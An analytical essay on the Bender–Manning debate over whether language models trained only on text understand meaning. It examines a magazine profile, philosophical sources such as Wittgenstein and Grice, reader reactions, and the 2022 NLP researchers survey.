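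Weil infers from this that "LLMs are not the octopus," but that doesn't follow from what Manning wrote. He disagrees with Bender about whether the octopus understands anything. The octopus has noticed which words appear in similar contexts, so it has a network too, though a small one. By Manning's definition, it understands a little of what the islanders write, and a model trained on billions of words understands more.

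The word "antiquated" is also Weil's. In the remarks she quotes, Manning calls the referential view "standard" and "narrow" but declines to call it completely invalid.

Other parts of the interview support Weil's picture of Manning. When he told her that defining meaning is "difficult", he was describing a real gap in his essay. He explains meaning as arising from "understanding" a network, but doesn't say what it takes to understand one or how dense it has to be. His case rests on one example, the name of an instrument, and on the reader's feeling that the word would have some meaning for them. This is an appeal to intuition, and "isn't a very formal argument" describes it fairly, though he may have been talking about something else. In the article, the remark comes after he compares LLMs with metalworking and steam power, so "this" may refer to his sense that the technology is revolutionary.

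### What philosophers and linguists agreed on

Weil writes that until recently, philosophers and linguists agreed with Bender that meaning requires referents. Weil has good support for part of this claim. Manning himself calls the referential approach dominant in both fields, and Lake and Murphy say that semantics is referential in most of philosophy and linguistics.

But the dominant view has long had dissenters. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, the usual source for the use theory of meaning, came out in 1953. Lake and Murphy cite Gottlob Frege, who in 1892 distinguished what a word stands for from its sense, the way it presents that thing. They add that most psychologists treat word meanings as links to concepts in the mind, since nobody can mentally represent every dog in every possible world.

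The agreement that Weil describes is also agreement with her version of Bender's position. Bender's own definition of meaning relies on communicative intents, which Weil doesn't report. The closest ancestor of this definition in philosophy is the work of Paul Grice, who in 1957 set out to explain linguistic meaning by what speakers mean. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reports that later theorists have "pervasively appealed" to speakers' intentions, even when describing the shared standards of a community, so Bender's own position also has plenty of support. The same paper holds that chatbots do produce meaningful language, so philosophers who know this tradition well can still disagree with Bender about chatbots.

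A theory of what meanings are also doesn't settle how anyone could learn them. For example, the claim that "dog" denotes a function from possible worlds to sets leaves open whether a reader could work out that function from text alone.

### Two uses of Wittgenstein

Both sides appeal to Wittgenstein. Weil reports that Bender invoked him on the 2022 panel when she introduced her point about joint attention. Bender therefore takes him to support the view that language is a shared activity in which people work towards agreement about what they have communicated.

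Manning quoted Wittgenstein in a 2024 talk at a conference on language modeling in Philadelphia. His slides, *Meaning and Intelligence in Language Models* (Manning, 2024), put a passage from the *Investigations* underneath Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. In the passage, Wittgenstein criticizes people who think of a word's meaning as separate from the word, as a cow is separate from the money that buys it. He suggests thinking instead about money and its use. This is a stronger objection to the denotational view than to Bender's, because the intent in her view is already close to what someone is using a word to do.

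Manning then quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language", which Wittgenstein applied to a large class of cases but not to all. Manning draws from it a view he calls inferentialism, that understanding means appreciating which ways of using language are appropriate or inappropriate in a context, which might be visual, textual, conversational or sociological. Manning describes meaning as "gradient" because a person can know how to use a word in some contexts and not in others. He thinks Alan Turing argued for essentially the same notion in 1950.

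This is better than the essay, where Manning put "use theory of meaning" in parentheses after "distributional semantics", as though they were the same. Lücking and colleagues complain that researchers in practice equate use with occurrence in collections of text. *The Singleton Fallacy* gives an example of what this leaves out. Someone carrying a heavy object comes up to you and calls out "door!" You could reply "yes, it is", which would show that you know what a door is, but the person wants you to open it. A transcript would include the word but might not mention the heavy object or that you opened the door.

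Another question is who decides whether a word is used appropriately. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reads the later Wittgenstein as holding that people who take part in a linguistic practice are accountable to one another for how they use words. A model can learn a great deal about the standards they apply from text, which includes their arguments and corrections. It is harder to say whether a model can be accountable to anyone, and the question is difficult to avoid because the part of Wittgenstein that Bender draws on involves two people working towards agreement.

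In the same talk Manning considered vision-language models, which train on images as well as text. The referential view might suggest that these models have meaning and text-only models have none, but Manning wrote, "I personally think not". He objected to giving certain kinds of sensory evidence special status when everything ends up as electrical signals in the brain. He allowed that the real world "may in some sense be privileged", but said that virtual worlds and language itself are also contexts that can give words meaning.

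The point about electrical signals needs qualifying, because a signal from the eye depends on the object in front of it, while a sentence depends on what a writer chose to say about the object. But the sentence usually depends indirectly on the object too, which is enough for Manning's argument. Bender could also reject where the referential view draws the line, since she thinks pictures help only if they show what people intend.

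In his slides for a February 2025 keynote, *Large Language Models in 2025* (Manning, 2025), Manning writes that, with enough scale, a model appears to be "a machine that understands language! And the world!" Seven slides later, above some results about legal research tools that make things up, he writes, "Models don't understand well what they read!" Someone who thinks that understanding comes in degrees can accept both statements. But a view compatible with both is hard to test, and Manning has not said what a text-trained model would have to get wrong for him to conclude that it understood nothing.

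### Whether a network of words reaches the world

Lake and Murphy argue that human word meanings must also be grounded in perception and action. They list five things that knowing words lets people do, and illustrate them with a family dinner. Someone sees food on a knife and says the knife is dirty. The speaker wants a particular kind of knife, so chooses the words "butter knife". A listener has to fetch the right object and work out how "butter" changes "knife". Children who hear that forks go on the left may one day set a table differently.

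A model trained only on text can interpret "butter knife" and learn the rule about forks. It can't see the dirty knife or hand anyone a clean one, and it doesn't want butter. Lake and Murphy ask whether such models are good theories of human psychology, and they say that many useful applications don't need to be. Manning could accept almost all of this, since he never claims that the models' meanings match a person's.

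Lake and Murphy also describe word meaning as part of a network. In one of their examples, Marjorie can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Todd understands because he connects the word "dog" with what he knows about feeding dogs and letting them out. People have written about this often enough for a model to learn it from text. But Lake and Murphy think the concepts in the network also connect to the world through perception and movement.

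In the shehnai example, the person who hears "a traditional Indian oboe" has presumably seen pipes and heard music, so only one word in their network is new. For a text-trained model, every word is like "shehnai", including "oboe" and "pipe", and the same is true for the visitor to Bender's Thai library. The person's partial understanding therefore doesn't show that the model understands anything. More connections may well bring more meaning, but a network made entirely of words could still have none.

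Manning replies that grounding, too, is a matter of degree. The 2024 version of the example moves from holding the instrument to seeing a picture, hearing a description, and finally reading a sentence, and the word keeps some meaning at each step. This is a good answer to anyone who demands direct experience of the world for each word. To answer the objection to the network as a whole, he needs a reason to think that connections between words carry information about things.

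Manning said in a 2026 podcast, Latent Space's *Moonlake*, that language is an "abstracted representation" of the world that human beings designed. Anyone who describes a person as a condescending professor has picked out what matters from an enormous amount of detail, and a system that started from pixels would need vastly more data to reach the same description. The experiments that match words with photographs by their patterns of similarity support him on this point, because they could not work if relations among words had nothing to do with relations among things.

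*The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* questions Manning's claim that LLMs understand meaning, but agrees that they can achieve a lot with text. It distinguishes co-text, the words around a word, from context, the situation in which people make sense of it. It argues that LLMs don't understand context by themselves but compensate for its absence remarkably well, because patterns in human language are tied to the situations in which people use it.

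Some context is systematically missing from text. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models communication with four variables. A speaker in a context C chooses an utterance U to convey an intended meaning M, and a listener who shares C infers a meaning M̂ from U. The speaker can leave out whatever C makes clear. At the dinner table, for example, "that one's dirty" is enough. A collection of text keeps U but loses much of C, so it probably contains little of what was too obvious to mention. This is one explanation for the incompleteness that Manning admits.

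Bender would be more concerned about M. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) looks for M in language models by using simple classifiers to read their internal states, and finds that models represent what the sender of a message meant more reliably than they act on it. It also connects its result for a base model, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, to a conjecture that a system trained to predict text comes to represent the agent behind the text. If that holds up, form carries some evidence of intent.

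Manning's work has meanwhile moved beyond text. He appeared on the podcast for Moonlake AI, a start-up that builds interactive simulated worlds, and so had a commercial interest in the subject. He said there that language is "clearly not the whole world", and that a system has a model of the world only if it can predict what an action will change. This brings him close to Lake and Murphy on the importance of action. He also said that in current vision-language models language does "90% of the work", and he rejected the view, which he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that intelligence is basically visual. Chimpanzees have excellent vision and memory, he argued, and humans pulled far ahead because they developed language. That is a good reason to think that perception isn't enough without language, but it doesn't show that a system with language can do without perception. Tenenbaum,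 in *Language Is Not All You Need*, cites young children and animals, which learn quickly and robustly without language.

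## How readers took the exchange

Bender liked the profile. On 10 March 2023, nine days after it appeared, she complained on Twitter that the world's most famous linguist, meaning Noam Chomsky, had got it "largely wrong" in an essay on ChatGPT that the New York Times had published that week. "So, read this, not that", she wrote, with a link that apparently led to the profile, since she then thanked Weil again for her reporting. Chomsky is as dismissive of chatbots as Bender is, but she called the debate over his best-known theory, that people are born with a universal grammar, "completely beside the point".

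Bill Benzon copied Bender's posts thanking Weil onto his blog, New Savanna. The posts don't mention Manning or correct Weil's use of "referents", though Bender's own paper explains meaning in terms of communicative intents. Bender could thank Weil without agreeing with every sentence, so the posts are poor evidence of what she thought of the Manning passage. No public reply by Manning has turned up, though he was still disputing Bender and Koller's definition of meaning in his 2024 talk.

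The other reactions below are only examples, from people who write publicly about language or technology. One saved copy of Weil's article shows 94 comments on the magazine's site alone.

### The octopus without Manning

Several people who recommended the article did not mention Manning. Bergstrom, a biologist at Bender's university, called it a "must-read article" about her efforts to deflate the hype and about the people behind it. The novelist Cory Doctorow tweeted that readers could get "a good sense of her position" from Weil's profile. In *the design choice to make ChatGPT sound like a human*, Levine instead took from the article the point that somebody had chosen to make chatbots write in the first person.

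Jason Kottke's post *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* quoted Weil's version of the octopus story in full, along with her explanation that LLMs lack "embodied referents". Kottke added a comparison with a self-driving car, which he said is like a precocious four-year-old at the wheel and does well until it has to make a hard decision. In a mailing list message titled *Bender's Octopus*, Swobe (2023) quoted the same story, inserting "[ChatGPT]" after the word "octopus", and introduced it as Bender's argument that LLMs "are not conscious or human-like as they lack referents."

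Bender and Koller were arguing about meaning, which is a separate question from consciousness. Swobe may have brought in consciousness from the mailing list's own debates, but the term "referents" came from Weil. Readers who learned of the argument through these two posts also got Weil's merged ending, in which the catapult is advice about the bear, and were not told that a prominent researcher disagreed.

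Downes, who writes about online learning, was "disappointed" by the article. He compared the octopus to the Chinese Room, John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Downes thought that both arguments assume what they set out to prove. If human thinking takes place in a neural network, he argued, then it is "essentially stochastic" too, which is close to the point Altman made as a joke. But Downes describes human thinking as matching present perceptions to past ones, and a model trained only on text has no perceptions to match. His argument may show that a machine could think, but not that it could learn to do so from text alone.

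### Readers who took up the dispute

The blogger behind Language Hat, a long-running blog about language, was glad to find "an actual linguist" speaking about chatbots "with eloquence and conviction". *Linguist vs. Chatbots* quotes long stretches of Weil's profile, including Manning's introduction as Bender's nemesis, the size of his class and his venture fund. The extract breaks off after his remark about a "standard 20th-century philosophy-of-language position" and resumes with Bender in Toronto. In the profile, Manning next says that he wouldn't call the position completely invalid, but that it is narrow. Someone who read only the extract would learn what Manning rejects and where he has invested, but not his reasons. The cut is natural in a post written to praise Bender, and the blogger urged people to click through.

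One commenter, whom others call TR, had evidently read more than the extract, since the comment discusses the bear and Blake Lemoine, which the extract leaves out. TR thought Bender was right to sound the alarm but wrong about the octopus. Most people have never faced a bear and would have to rely on what they had heard, so the octopus's messages could contain useful advice too. TR argued that saying the octopus "has no referents" begs the question. TR added that a person asked to guess the next word would use a mental model of the world, and that whether language models have one is "a matter for empirical research, not assumption". According to TR, some experiments already suggested that they have a partial and not very human-like model.

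TR admitted not having read Bender and Koller's paper, and joked that the magazine might have taken more care over Bender's earrings than over her arguments. The suspicion was partly right, since "no referents" is Weil's phrase. Reading the paper wouldn't have removed TR's objection, though, because its definition of meaning invites much the same one. The appeal to experiments is the most useful part of the comment, since it describes evidence that could count for or against either side. It also puts TR fairly close to Manning, but neither TR nor anyone else mentions him in about sixty comments. Readers who disagreed with Bender seem to have found very little they could use in Weil's version of his view.

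Another commenter replied that GPT-3 had handled the bear scenario in 2020, and concluded that an octopus that had read enough "absolutely needs no grounded experience to provide meaningful feedback". Bender could grant that the feedback would help A and still deny that the octopus meant anything by it. David Eddyshaw, a regular commenter, cited a Hausa proverb for this distinction: "Like John Smith doesn't mean that he is John Smith."

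Much of the thread consists of people trying out ChatGPT. John Cowan asked it whether frogs can receive Anglican ordination, and it answered seriously that they cannot. Cowan accepted the answer as correct but complained that ChatGPT had failed to recognize that the question was silly. In Bender's terms, it had missed the communicative intent. Others pointed out that many people answer silly questions in earnest, so some humans would fail the test too.

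Benzon gave Manning more space than any of the others did, quoting all three paragraphs on meaning. He called "stochastic parrot" rhetorically brilliant but misleading. He also noted that Weil describes Manning as proposing the term "distributional semantics", and assumed Manning knew it was much older. Benzon credited the term to "Raymond Firth" in the late 1950s, but Raymond Firth was an anthropologist. The linguist was J. R. Firth, who can more safely be credited with the idea than with the term. In slides for a talk to linguists, Bender (2024) traces the idea to Zellig Harris in 1954 and Firth in 1957. She accepts that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, but adds that distributions also carry much else, such as social biases, and that they carry "nothing like understanding". She and Manning therefore agree that contexts are evidence about meaning, but disagree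 about whether a system that has learned the contexts understands anything.

Benzon's own view takes something from each of them. He writes it as two equations:

meaning = intention + semanticity

semanticity = relationality + adhesion

Relationality, the relations among words, is Manning's subject, and intention is Bender's. Adhesion seems to be whatever attaches words to things. The scheme is useful because it separates intentions from referents, which Weil conflates. The plus signs are harder to interpret. If the parts add up, a model trained on text has some meaning, and Manning is right that meaning comes in degrees. If meaning needs every part, as Benzon suggests when he says "We need both", a model without intentions has no meaning.

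One of Benzon's readers asked why the octopus couldn't recognise a bear as another predator, like a shark, and advise A to run away, hide and use camouflage. The reader was also surprised to learn that Bender's position is, or was, the standard one. The reader got that idea from Weil's sentence about what philosophers and linguists used to agree on.

On the discussion site Hubski, b_b objected to Manning's remark that facial expressions and head tilts add only "marginal" information. b_b argued that a two-word curse can express hostility, affection, disbelief or desire, and that the listener can tell which only from this supposedly marginal information. The example shows how much a face or a tone can convey, but b_b goes too far in saying that nothing else can settle the meaning. Readers of novels can usually tell from the surrounding text whether a character is swearing at an enemy or teasing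 a friend. The example also concerns what a speaker means on one occasion, which is where Bender's case is already strongest.

A second Hubski reader said that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who are known for research on judgement and decisions, had measured communication as 80 per cent nonverbal. Popular figures like this usually come from Albert Mehrabian's experiments in the 1960s. Those experiments concerned how people convey feelings and attitudes, so they don't show that 80 per cent of all communication is nonverbal.

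b_b was no enemy of the technology. ChatGPT had helped to design an experiment and had cut five or ten hours of searching to about twenty minutes, and b_b compared it to Microsoft Word. This is roughly the "useful tools for humans" that Bender asked for on the panel.

Someone who replied to Bergstrom's post quoted most of Weil's paragraph about the panel, sided with Bender on relationships, and added that treating people as machines leads to the gas chamber. Manning says nothing close to this in that paragraph. The person replying had presumably connected the panel with the later part of the article, where Bender lectures on dehumanisation, and Weil's ordering makes that connection easy to make.

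### The survey of 2022

None of these readers could tell from the article how many researchers agreed with Bender or with Manning. A group led by Julian Michael, who had earlier written the long reply to the octopus paper, had surveyed researchers on nearly the same question in May and June 2022, a few weeks before the panel.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) aimed to survey active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. By their count, 6,323 people qualified. Of the 480 who completed the survey, 327 met the definition, or about 5 per cent of those eligible. Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement, fully or weakly, or decline to take a side, but they could not give a neutral answer. They also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree.

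One statement in the survey was that some generative model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing resources, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed. On average, respondents predicted that 49 per cent would agree, so they also knew that they were divided.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the word as they thought the community should, so two respondents with identical beliefs about the models could have given opposite answers. The statement is also mild enough that many views would justify agreeing with it, including Manning's claim that meaning comes in degrees. Disagreeing requires the stronger view that no amount of text would produce anything that deserves to be called understanding, which is close to what Bender and Koller had argued.

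When the model could also learn from images or from sensors and devices that act on the world, agreement rose to 67 per cent, though a third of respondents still had doubts. About a sixth of respondents seem to have thought that text alone is too little but that text with some access to the world might be enough. This view is closer to the position Weil attributes to Bender than to Bender's own, and Manning rejects it.

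The even split depends a good deal on who answered. Americans made up 58 per cent of the respondents but only 35 per cent of the association's members. Among respondents, 61 per cent of Americans agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 per cent of Europeans, so a sample with fewer Americans might well have produced a majority who disagreed. Men were also more likely to agree than women (58 per cent compared with 37). Researchers in Asia and the Pacific were badly under-represented, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five points either way.

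With those reservations, putting one professor from each side on a stage was a fair way to represent this question. On some other questions the field leaned towards Bender. About 74 per cent of respondents thought private firms had too much influence over the field's direction, including 58 per cent of those working in industry, so many researchers shared Weil's worry about money. Only 17 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, though respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would. Exactly half said that some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure, a question close to the panel's official topic.

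Michael and colleagues advised people addressing a broad NLP audience not to assume either that language models understand language or that they don't. Weil, writing for a different audience, used Bender's answer to explain what an LLM is, and her readers were less likely to notice the assumption.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* reports a later survey on a related question. Of 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience, only 29 per cent regarded current NLP systems as intelligent. This doesn't show that opinion had moved towards Bender since 2022, because the question was about intelligence rather than understanding and the respondents came from more fields.

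### Taking sides

For Quanta Magazine's oral history *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field* (2025), John Pavlus interviewed 19 researchers, including Bender but not Manning. Bender recalled that the octopus paper grew out of "unending arguments on Twitter", which Koller hoped a peer-reviewed version would settle. "It did not put an end to it", she said. Michael called his reply to the paper a takedown, though he had asked Bender to read a draft and she had corrected some of his misunderstandings.

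Ellie Pavlick, of Brown University, spoke of "understanding wars", which grew worse after the stochastic parrots paper. The Yale linguist R. Thomas McCoy remembered that people were asking whether one was for or against LLMs. Kalika Bali, of Microsoft Research India, thought Bender had raised issues the field should consider, but disliked that the whole community "organized themselves for and against the paper". Bali left Twitter because it was so stressful to see respected colleagues "drawing swords at each other". Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, admired people in both camps and "didn't know what side to be on".

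Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, felt that anyone who wanted to do lasting research had to choose a side, because that choice dictated how they looked at problems. Dugan also remembered a group "sort of in the middle", which a debate between two people leaves out. These memories date from several years later and are not always exact. For example, Dugan recalled the organisers distributing much of the 2022 survey at the association's conference, but only 3 per cent of respondents said they had heard of it through the advertising there.

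Linguists did not all share the view that Weil's phrase "the basic tenets of linguistics" implies. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, set out to expose GPT-3 as a "party trick" by giving it logic questions, but after several attempts he had to tell his group that it was much more than that. Anna Rogers, answering as a linguist, didn't think LLMs were a paradigm shift, because researchers had been training systems on large amounts of text since about 2013 in the hope that it would help with other tasks. McCoy said that LLMs had made some old philosophical debates in linguistics "empirically testable", which is what TR had asked for on Language Hat. Tal Linzen, who works at both New York University and Google, found it confusing to pretend that a scientific conversation was going on when some participants had a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion.
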